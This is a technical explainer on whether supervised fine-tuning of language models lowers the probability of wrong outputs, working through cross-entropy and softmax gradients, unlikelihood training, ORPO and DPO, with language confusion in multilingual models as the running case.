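# Does supervised fine-tuning on correct examples suppress wrong outputs? Cross-entropy, the softmax and the missing negative signal

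## How models are fine-tuned on examples, and what mixed-language replies are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but is poor at doing what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025 draft) gives an example from early work with GPT, in which the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts, pair each one with a good response, and train the model further to predict those responses.

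SFT trains models only on good responses, but fine-tuned models still make mistakes that do not appear in their examples. For instance, a reply may drift into a language the user did not want. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* that this happens because SFT raises the probability of the right tokens without explicitly penalizing the wrong ones. An obvious objection is that probabilities sum to one, so whatever the right token gains, other tokens must lose.

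### From a prefix to a token

At each step the model's input is the prefix, which is the prompt together with every response token so far. From the prefix the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

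Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the prefix "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
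| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is always positive. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so after any prefix, many unlikely tokens each have a small probability.

The software then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "all", and tends to produce dull, repetitive text. The more common method is sampling, a random draw weighted by probability, in which "that" comes up about 8 times in 100. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in plain sampling, unlikely tokens are individually rare but together come up often enough to spoil sentences. One fix is to divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, as the last column of the table shows, and a temperature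 above 1 spreads it more evenly. The software adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

Training needs a number that says how badly the model predicted the example, and for language models that number is the cross-entropy loss. In its general form it is a sum over the vocabulary, −Σ y(w) log p(w), where y(w) is the correct distribution and p(w) the model's. In an SFT example the correct distribution is as blunt as it could be: 1 for the token that stands in the example and 0 for all the others. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves

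loss = −log p(token in the example)

If the example continues with "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, or 0.82 with natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the loss is −log 0.08, about 2.5. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

The tokens whose terms vanished are the competing tokens. Some of them would also be good continuations. "So long and thanks for the" could start a fine sentence, but at this position "the" is a competitor just as a random Russian syllable would be. The two readings of SFT interpret this formula differently. It contains only the right token's probability and doesn't mark any other token as bad. But that probability is a softmax output, so it depends on every competitor's logit through the denominator.

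For a whole response, the natural quantity is the sequence log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix:

log p(response | prompt) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, tokens before t)

Suppose the response is "all the". In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all". The response therefore has probability 0.34 and log-probability −1.08. The SFT loss is the negative of this log-probability, often divided by the number of tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on training a research agent, describes a typical method, a mask that multiplies the loss by 1 on the assistant's tokens and by 0 on instructions and tool outputs.

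During SFT, the prefix at every position comes from the example. If the model would have put "the" where the example has "all", the prefix for the next position still contains "all". This is called teacher forcing. When the model later writes for a user, each prefix contains whatever the model has already written, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning on clean Korean responses therefore gives the model practice at continuing clean Korean, but none at continuing a Korean sentence that already has an English word in it.

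### Training that also uses bad responses

Unlike SFT, some other methods include an explicit negative signal, which is a training term that marks a particular output as unwanted and lowers its probability. Much of the data for these methods consists of preference pairs, which give a better response (chosen) and a worse one (rejected) to the same prompt. In a pair from Lee and colleagues, the prompt asks in Korean for tips on preparing for a trip, the chosen response is a numbered list in Korean, and the rejected response is the same advice in English.

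Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs directly. It compares the model with a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and uses the loss

−log σ( β [ log p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows relative to the reference, and it depends on nothing but that gap. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard choice for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. A relative, ORPO, adds a penalty on the rejected response to the ordinary SFT loss.

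In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of training on fixed responses. A program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the dominant choice for training reasoning models, the developer samples several answers to one prompt and weights each by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the developer samples four answers to a Korean prompt and gives a reward of +1 for clean Korean and −1 for mixed text, the scheme that *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried. If three are clean and one is mixed, the average is 0.5, each clean answer gets a weight of about +0.58, and the mixed one gets about −1.73. If all four are clean, every weight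 is zero and the model learns nothing about language from the group. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on text from the current model, so it can penalise only the mistakes that appear in the samples.

### Language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* for a model's failure to keep to the language the user wants. Sometimes the user names that language, as in an English prompt that ends "Reply in Turkish". More often the user writes in Korean, for example, and expects a reply in Korean. Other writers call the fault language mixing or unexpected code-switching.

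The error can affect a single word, a line or the whole reply, and Marchisio and colleagues print an example of each. Asked in Korean for school material on digital citizenship, Cohere's Command R wrote a fluent Korean reply with the English word "would" in the middle of one sentence, where it has no grammatical function. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, began answering a Chinese question about the everyday uses of oil in Chinese, but after mentioning frying and grilling it finished the line in German. Llama 3 70B, from Meta, answered a Japanese request for a short article on rowing exercise entirely in English. The article is competent but of little use to someone who reads only Japanese.

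Marchisio and colleagues use "confusion" only for language switches that are errors. This excludes code-switching, in which bilingual speakers alternate between languages on purpose and by rules their listeners share. Borrowed terms are not errors either, since a Japanese writer will normally put "AI" in Latin letters. Whether a switch is an error depends on what the writer or reader wanted, which a program that checks character sets cannot detect. For example, one sample reply in Lee and colleagues explains the two ends of a battery in Korean, with "positive terminal" and "negative terminal" in brackets after the Korean terms, much as a Korean textbook might print them. The same reply also has "starting point" in English in mid-sentence, for no evident reason, and an automatic count treats both uses of English alike.

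### The same initials for different measures

Most of the evidence on language confusion consists of scores called LPR and WPR, and the scores are not comparable from paper to paper.

Marchisio and colleagues use two measures. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the percentage of responses in which every line passes an automatic language detector. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the percentage of those passing responses that contain no wrong-language word. For languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Korean or Arabic, the word check looks for English dictionary words. For languages in Latin script, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it would miss a German word in a French sentence. The two scores need to be read together because WPR leaves out every response that fails the line check. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English and one entirely in Arabic would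 have an LPR of 1% but a WPR of 100%.

Lee and colleagues credit their measures to that paper but define them differently. Their WPR is the share of all tokens that are in the target language, and their LPR is the share of sentences with at least 90% of their tokens in that language. Choo and colleagues compute WPR as a share of words. They also describe their measure as in line with the earlier definition, although that definition counts responses. They add the response pass rate (RPR), the share of responses with no wrong-language word anywhere. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) instead reports error rates averaged over tokens, lines and whole responses.

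A hypothetical example shows how much the numbers can differ. It has 100 Korean replies, each with ten sentences of ten words, and ten of the replies contain one stray English word each. Each word counts as one token, and the line detector is assumed to still identify every line as Korean.

| Measure | What it is a share of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LPR, Marchisio and colleagues | responses | 100% |
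| WPR, Marchisio and colleagues | responses without line errors | 90% |
| LPR, Lee and colleagues | sentences | 100% |
| WPR, Lee and colleagues | tokens | 99.9% |
| WPR, Choo and colleagues | words | 99.9% |
| RPR, Choo and colleagues | responses | 90% |

One user in ten gets a flawed reply, which is easy to miss when the token-based score is 99.9%. The RPR also depends heavily on whether English counts as an error, as it does in the table. Before any fine-tuning, the models tested by Choo and colleagues had an average RPR of 96.68% with English treated as neutral and 63.27% with English treated as an error.

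### What has to be settled

When a reply slips into the wrong language, tokens in the right language are usually still among the model's top candidates, but the model gives them too little probability. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports probabilities from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at points where a token from another language had entered the pool for sampling. The wrong-language token was the most probable one in 56.74% of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29%.

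Even a small probability of a wrong-language token matters, because a reply contains many tokens. If wrong-language tokens together hold 0.1% of the probability at each position, a 500-token reply has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. At 0.001% per position, the chance is about 0.5%. A method that lowers the probability of wrong tokens may therefore still leave many mixed replies. The prefixes matter too, because SFT trains the model on prefixes from its examples, while in use the model continues prefixes it wrote itself. The question is whether raising the probability of the right token in training lowers the probability of the wrong ones, after which prefixes, and by how much.

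## The view that cross-entropy puts no penalty on wrong outputs

The complaint that likelihood training leaves faults in place was first made about repetition, several years before anyone applied it to mixed languages. Language models of the late 2010s often repeated themselves, especially under greedy decoding. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model, continuing a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, lists a few languages and then writes "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. In the paper's tests, 44% of the four-word sequences in a model's greedy continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

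Welleck and colleagues argued that a primary cause was the likelihood objective, the same loss that SFT uses. They allowed that the network architecture, the nature of human language and the use of fixed training texts, which other researchers had blamed, might also contribute. They objected that the likelihood objective improves the whole distribution over next tokens without making sure that the right token ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only the top token. They also objected that it trains the model to predict a single token after a human-written prefix, so small errors can build up once the model continues its own text.

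### Unlikelihood training

Their remedy adds a second term to the loss. For an unwanted token of probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p)

This is about 0.01 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so training reduces it by pushing p down. The full loss at each position becomes

loss = −log p(token in the example) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

where the sum runs over a list of unwanted tokens c, the negative candidates, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

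Welleck and colleagues tried two ways of building that list. At the token level, the list holds every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the one that comes next in the example. This needs no human labels, but the list usually includes common tokens such as "the" and the comma. That was partly deliberate, since their models also overused common words. At the sequence level, the model writes 100 tokens after a 50-token prefix, and the training program then penalises each token that belongs to a repeated run of words.

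They tested both on a 16-layer model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of duplicate four-word sequences under greedy decoding and under beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one.

| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| With token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| With sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% |
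| With both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a 97% reduction in repetition, compares the first greedy result with the last beam-search result. With greedy decoding for both, the reduction is still 87%. The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. A similar treatment cut GPT-2's repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons.

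The most important result for the account of SFT is that perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss on human text and write very differently, so a low loss does not prove that a fault is gone.

The sequence-level method adds a penalty but also trains the model on its own text, and either change could have helped. The token-level method is a cleaner test because it keeps the human prefixes and adds only the penalty. It removed about a third of the repetition.

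The unlikelihood penalty has no upper limit and is steepest where the model is most confident. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model away from the output of a "negative teacher", a model that reasons badly. Unlikelihood training suits this purpose poorly, because a bad reasoner also gives high probability to commas and ordinary grammatical words, and penalising those produces exploding gradients and damages the model's basic command of language. Unlikelihood training therefore works only if the tokens to penalise are well chosen.

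### The zeros in the loss

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, turned the complaint into an argument about SFT itself. They start from the zeros that remove every competing token from the cross-entropy loss. With the four-word vocabulary from Jurafsky and Martin, and "all" as the token in the example, the loss is

−(1 × log 0.44 + 0 × log 0.33 + 0 × log 0.15 + 0 × log 0.08)

Hong and colleagues infer that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens", so they think SFT on a chosen response has no mechanism for penalising the rejected response to the same prompt. SFT also adapts the model to a domain such as dialogue, which makes that domain's tokens more probable in both good and bad responses. They conclude that the rejected response's log-probability will rise along with the chosen one's.

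A missing penalty could explain why a bad response stays as probable as it was, but not why it becomes more probable. Something would have to raise its probability, and the zero terms in the cross-entropy loss do not.

In a pilot study, Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open-weight model from Meta, on HH-RLHF, a collection of preference pairs from Anthropic. They trained it only on the chosen responses and recorded the log-probability of the rejected responses in each batch. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and the rejected responses were sometimes more probable.

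The pilot tested only one small model on one dataset. The model, OPT-350M, was also a plain pretrained model, so much of what it learned may have been the dialogue format that good and bad responses share. But the pilot does show that training on good responses does not necessarily make bad ones less probable.

### The ORPO penalty

ORPO builds a penalty into SFT, so that developers need no separate stage of preference training. For each response it takes the average log-probability per token and converts that average back into a probability P. Without the averaging, any long response would have a P too close to zero to be useful. The odds of a response are

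odds = P / (1 − P)

and the loss is

loss = SFT loss on the chosen response + λ × [ −log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) ) ]

Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the term in square brackets is 0.51. If P for the rejected response falls to 0.2, the ratio rises to 4 and the term drops to 0.22. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to the SFT loss. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft.

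The gradient of the penalty has two factors. One is 1 / (1 + odds ratio), which is close to 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds and close to 0 when the chosen response is far ahead. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have little effect. The other factor raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each scaled by 1 / (1 − P). This scaling grows with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9, contrary to the paper's claim that it strengthens the update when P is low. The printed gradient also lacks a minus sign, and without it the penalty would push both responses the wrong way.

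Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities to make the penalty milder. When they used a ratio of probabilities instead, the log-probability of rejected responses dropped much faster, and they warn that pushing it down too hard can make the model's text degenerate.

ORPO is a close relative of unlikelihood training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show that its penalty equals

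−log P(chosen) − log(1 − P(rejected)) + a correction that depends on both

The middle term is the unlikelihood loss applied to a whole response instead of a single token. Developers no longer have to list unwanted tokens, but they need a bad response for every prompt.

Whether the penalty really lowers the rejected responses depends on λ. With λ = 1, and the model and data of the pilot, their log-probability fell while that of the chosen responses rose about as much as under SFT. Hong and colleagues also tried three weights on Mistral 7B, using UltraFeedback, another set of preference pairs:

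| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more probable | no fall, and close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | more probable | less probable |
| 1.0 | less probable | less probable, with a wider gap |

Their best-known models were trained with a weight of 0.1, so the quality of those models did not come from a fall in the probability of rejected responses. The worked example above suggests why that probability didn't fall. At λ = 0.1, the SFT term pulls up the chosen response's average log-probability with a weight of 1, while the penalty pushes down the rejected response's with a weight of about 0.07. A heavier penalty was not a clear improvement. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, λ = 1 gave better role-play and humanities answers than λ = 0.1 but worse mathematics, reasoning and information extraction.

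ORPO's benchmark results were strong for early 2024. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-2 7B with ORPO won 81% of comparisons, Meta's chat version won 71%, and Mistral 7B with ORPO won up to 91%. In tests on small OPT models, a separate scoring model rated ORPO's answers above those of SFT in 69% to 84% of cases. That comparison was uneven, because ORPO had up to ten passes through the data and SFT had one.

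Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that ORPO does better with a separate SFT stage first and an extra parameter to control the strength of the preference term. Once they had tuned every method, none clearly beat DPO. This counts against ORPO's single-stage recipe, but not against training on rejected responses, which DPO also does.

### Other measurements of rejected responses

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw the same rise in a far larger model, on a task with definite right answers. They sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-chat for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and ran SFT on the correct ones alone. The log-probability of the incorrect solutions rose along with that of the correct ones and stayed close to it. The model had already been through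 instruction tuning, so learning the chat format for the first time cannot explain the rise.

When Pang and colleagues trained on the pairs instead, with a DPO loss plus an SFT term, the correct solutions became more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Accuracy on test problems was 73.1%, against 65.2% for SFT on the correct solutions. They suggest the missing negative signal as one possible explanation for the difference. It cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO on the same pairs without the SFT term reached only 61.8%. When they ran SFT on the dataset's human-written solutions, the gap between correct and wrong solutions was slightly larger, but the correct ones barely became more probable.

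*Building Math Agents* supplies figures from a related set-up, in which the model trains on preference pairs with or without an added likelihood term on the chosen responses. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives these log-probabilities at the same point in training:

| Training | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | −166 | −350 |
| Preference loss and likelihood term | −126 | −222 |

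The likelihood term applied only to the chosen responses, yet the rejected ones ended up 128 higher, more than three times the gain of the chosen ones. Performance also got worse. Both runs included an explicit penalty on rejected responses, so the comparison shows how far a likelihood term can offset that penalty, not what SFT does alone.

Wrong outputs do not always become more probable. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound; "table salt" is correct and "salt water" is a tempting wrong option. On questions the model had not trained on, they then measured the probability of the correct answer, the most probable wrong option, an answer to a different science question, and text from an unrelated test. The correct answers became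 more probable and the other three became less probable, though the most probable wrong options fell very little.

These answers are only a few words long, while the dialogues and worked solutions in the other studies are many sentences long, so the results need not conflict. Even a slight fall gives the account some support. SFT raised accuracy from 60% to 66% but did little to separate right answers from plausible wrong ones.

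### From bad answers to wrong languages

Lee and colleagues took both the argument and the remedy from ORPO and applied them to mixed-language replies. They credit Marchisio and colleagues with the observation that an uncertain model falls back on frequent tokens from dominant languages, and they hypothesize that the missing penalty makes this bias worse.

To support this, they tracked two families of open-weight models, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, through pretraining. The loss on mixed-language responses fell steadily along with the loss on single-language responses. This held in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they took it as a sign that the models had not learned to disfavour mixing. That reading is too strong, because a model that gets better at Korean and at English will also get better at predicting a mixture of the two, even if it becomes no more likely to write one. The measurements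 also come from pretraining, before anyone has shown the model which language to reply in.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents tools for inspecting the internal workings of Alibaba's multilingual Qwen models and uses them to reduce unexpected code-switching. The team describes this failure as rare but important in practice, and as inherently hard for standard SFT to address because the training data encourage the model to match the target response but do not provide "an explicit negative signal against undesired language switching". In the team's results for two Qwen3 models, switches into Chinese, Russian and Korean each occurred in fewer than 1% of responses after SFT.

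An explicit penalty can also be weaker when the wrong output is rare. The Qwen Team say this happens with endless repetition, the fault that started the argument, because looping answers seldom appear among the samples that reinforcement learning scores.

Choo and colleagues also want to penalise the wrong language, but at the position where it first appears rather than across the whole response. They argue that penalising a whole response also makes the sound text around the error less likely. Their objections to SFT differ from those of Lee and colleagues. They say it needs a lot of good data and can make a model lose abilities it already had.

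### The formula, the response and the behaviour

*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful statement of this view. It describes SFT as having "one-sided optimization power" because SFT raises the probability of the tokens in a good answer but does not guarantee a low probability for the tokens in a bad one. Its example is the question of which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The right and wrong answers are identical until the last token, which is "9" in the right answer and "11" in the wrong one. Training on the right answer raises the probability of "9", but "11" may still have a high probability.

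Suppose training raises the probability of the correct token, "9", from 0.40 to 0.60 and lowers that of the wrong token, "11", from 0.45 to 0.35. A user who samples an answer will still get the wrong one about a third of the time. This version of the account requires only that the wrong answer's probability fall too little, not that it rise or stay the same.

Guo and colleagues respond with a loss that puts downward pressure on all possible responses to a prompt. They estimate this pressure by sampling likely bad answers from the original model. In the simpler of their two versions, the extra term has a temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, the term is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Below 1, it adds to the downward pressure that SFT already applies, most strongly on the responses that the model currently makes most probable.

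Other statements of this view are less careful and do not distinguish between claims about the loss formula, the probability of a whole wrong response, and the model's behaviour.

The formula for the SFT loss has no explicit term for wrong outputs. But when Hong and colleagues write that the logits of non-answer tokens receive no direct penalty, they come close to making a claim about how a training step changes those logits. That change depends on the derivative of the loss, and the likelihood gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive acts on every token in the vocabulary.

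The claim about responses is that SFT makes a whole wrong response more probable. The formula alone cannot establish this, and measurements differ. Hong and colleagues and Pang and colleagues found a rise, while Hamdan and Yuret found a slight fall. Even a rise does not show that the faulty part of the response became more probable, because a sequence log-probability is a sum over tokens. Suppose a 50-token Korean reply contains one stray English word, which is a single token. If training raises the probability of each of the 49 Korean tokens from 0.3 to 0.4, the reply's log-probability rises by 14.1. If training also cuts the English token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, this lowers the sum by 4.6. The whole reply has become more probable, although the English word is now a hundred times less likely at that position.

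The behavioural claim, that fine-tuned models keep producing wrong outputs, can be true for reasons unrelated to a missing penalty. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for instruction following, notes that biased or unsafe output may persist after SFT. Its main criticism of SFT is that the model always trains on correct prefixes, which limits how well it generalises.

A model's behaviour can also differ from what the log-probabilities of stored responses suggest. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, adding the likelihood term raised the log-probability of the rejected responses from −350 to −222. Even at −222, a response has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁶, so the model would practically never produce it in either run. Users are affected by the combined probability of all the flawed responses the model could write, and to estimate that, researchers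 have to let the model generate responses and count the flawed ones.

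## The view that the softmax already lowers every competing token

The reply to the missing-penalty account starts from gradient descent, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each adjustable number in the model, then moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Whether SFT penalises a competing token therefore depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit. This derivative can be nonzero even when the token's own term has dropped out of the loss formula.

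### The gradient at one position

Call the token in the example the target. Writing out the softmax inside the loss gives

loss = −log p(target) = −z(target) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so every competing token's logit appears in the loss after all. The derivative of the log-sum with respect to zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum, which is just the softmax probability pⱼ. The term −z(target) adds −1 for the target and nothing for any other token. The derivatives are therefore

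- for the target: p(target) − 1
- for each competing token j: pⱼ

Gradient descent raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p(target) and lowers each competitor's logit in proportion to that competitor's probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give an example with four tokens of probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the target. The changes to their logits are proportional to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The decreases always add up to the increase, so Li and colleagues describe a training step as a transfer from all the competing tokens to the target.

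The zeros that Hong and colleagues pointed to do appear in the loss, where they multiply the logarithms of the competitors' probabilities. They would mean that the loss has no negative signal only if the target's probability could change independently of the others, which the softmax doesn't allow. A loss with no negative signal would be −z(target) alone, where z(target) is the target's logit. A model could lower that loss forever by raising all its logits equally, without changing any probability. The log-sum term in cross-entropy prevents this by pushing every logit down, including the target's.

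"No direct penalty" is still true in a narrow sense, because the value of the loss depends only on the target's probability. If the target has probability 0.60, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.40 belongs to good synonyms or to words in the wrong language. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that cross-entropy already contrasts the target with every other token, but they object that it groups harmful competitors with the far more numerous irrelevant ones.

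### Four tokens and one training step

Suppose the next word in a Korean example reply is a certain Korean word. The model gives that word a probability of 0.60, an equally acceptable Korean synonym 0.25, an English word 0.10 and a Chinese word 0.05. Suppose also that training can change the logits freely and takes one gradient step of size 1.

| | Korean target | Korean synonym | English word | Chinese word |
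|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Push on the logit | +0.40 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Probability after | 0.729 | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| Relative change | +22% | −37% | −26% | −23% |

Both wrong-language words lose about a quarter of their probability, although nothing in the training data marks them as wrong. But the synonym, which is an acceptable word, loses more. The English word was 40% as probable as the synonym before the step and is 46% as probable after it. Training has made the wrong words less probable overall but more probable relative to the synonym.

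A lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability, either. Suppose the model gives an English word a probability of 0.80, the Korean target 0.10, and a Chinese and a Russian word 0.05 each. The same step cuts the English word to 0.51 and raises the target to 0.35, but the Chinese and Russian words also rise, to 0.068 each. Their logits fall slightly, but the English word's logit falls so much further that their probabilities increase. A second step brings them down to 0.057. When the target is already the most probable token, every competitor loses probability at every step.

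### What an explicit penalty changes

We can now add an unlikelihood term, −log(1 − P), for the two wrong-language words, where P is their total probability, here 0.15. Its derivative with respect to each wrong word's logit is again that word's probability. For each acceptable word, with probability p, the derivative is −p × P/(1 − P), so the term pushes the target's logit up by 0.106 and the synonym's by 0.044. The table compares the result with the plain step and with a plain step of twice the size.

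| Training step | Korean target | Korean synonym | English word | Chinese word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.729 | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| SFT with unlikelihood term | 0.751 | 0.153 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| SFT, double step | 0.827 | 0.094 | 0.051 | 0.028 |

The explicit penalty doubles the push on the wrong words, and the English word loses 38% of its probability instead of 26%. The double SFT step suppresses the wrong words even further, but it also cuts the synonym's probability to 0.094. The penalty is more selective because it lowers the wrong words without lowering the synonym much beyond what SFT already does.

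The synonym gains none of the probability taken from the wrong words, though. The unlikelihood term pushes its logit up, but its probability ends at 0.153, slightly below the 0.159 it has after the plain step. The upward pushes are proportional to probability, so the target gets the largest push and gains all the probability that the other words lose. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a more severe form of this shift towards the most probable output, which they call the squeezing effect.

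Since the probabilities sum to one, 1 − P is the total probability of all the acceptable words. The unlikelihood term is therefore also a cross-entropy loss, with "any acceptable word" in place of a single target. If the target were the only acceptable word, the two losses would be identical, and adding the unlikelihood term would only double the step. The term's real contribution is the list of which competing words are unacceptable.

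The exact form of the penalty also matters. Welleck and colleagues add a separate term −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token instead of pooling them. Each term raises the logits of all other tokens, including other unwanted ones, so, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the penalty does not reliably lower every unwanted token. If one unwanted token has probability 0.6 and another has 0.1, the penalty pushes the second token's logit up by 0.05. The SFT loss pushes the same logit down by 0.10, so the logit still falls in this case.

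Welleck and colleagues derive the effect of combining SFT with a penalty on a single unwanted token. The penalty multiplies SFT's downward push on every harmless competitor by 1 − α × p/(1 − p), where p is the unwanted token's probability and α is the penalty's weight. With α = 1, this factor turns negative once p exceeds 1/2, and the combined loss then raises the logits of every token except the unwanted one.

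Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* that a penalty at full weight would produce exploding gradients and wipe out what the model had learned, because the ratio p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. But the ratio multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which shrink as p grows. At p = 0.99 the ratio is 99 and the other tokens together have a probability of 0.01, so the upward pushes on them add up to 0.99. The sum always equals p, which cannot exceed 1, so the push on the logits at each position is limited even though the unlikelihood loss itself is not.

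Their practical advice may still be sound. They use a weight of only 0.0001, and in their tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raising it to 0.0003 cut accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 35.4% to 26.7%. The drop is less likely to come from exploding gradients than from penalising every token in an incorrect solution, since most of those tokens are ordinary words and valid steps.

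Jiang and colleagues tested whether a more selective push helps. Their contrastive token loss compares the target only with a list of unwanted tokens and leaves every other logit alone:

log( 1 + Σ exp(z(unwanted) − z(target)) )

They added it to the ordinary loss and fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, with the 60 preceding tokens as the unwanted list. The table gives the share of repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding and the perplexity on long passages.

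| Training | Repeated sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.9% | 18.0 |
| With token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.9 |
| With token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 18.9 |
| With contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – |

The contrastive loss uses human-written prefixes, as plain cross-entropy does, so training on the model's own text cannot explain the gain. The softmax alone evidently lowered repeated words too weakly, and a penalty aimed at them almost eliminated the repetition. However, perplexity on short passages of 50 tokens rose from 26 to 64, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between training and test lengths. Once the researchers had removed highly repetitive passages from the comparison, human judges found no significant difference in overall quality between this model and the one with both unlikelihood penalties.

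### Why some probability remains

The downward push on a competing token is proportional to its probability, so it weakens as that probability falls. In the simplest case, a target and one competitor both start at 0.5. With steps of size 1, the competitor needs about 50 steps to fall to 1%, about 500 to reach 0.1% and about 5,000 to reach 0.01%. These counts don't predict how long a real network would take, because one step there changes many predictions at once, but they show how quickly the returns diminish. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training can keep lowering the competitor's probability without ever eliminating it.

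The push from an unlikelihood term is also proportional to the unwanted token's probability, so it fades in the same way. At a weight of 1, the term halves the number of steps in the two-token case. A developer needs a very large weight or a different kind of loss to keep a strong push on a token with probability 0.0001.

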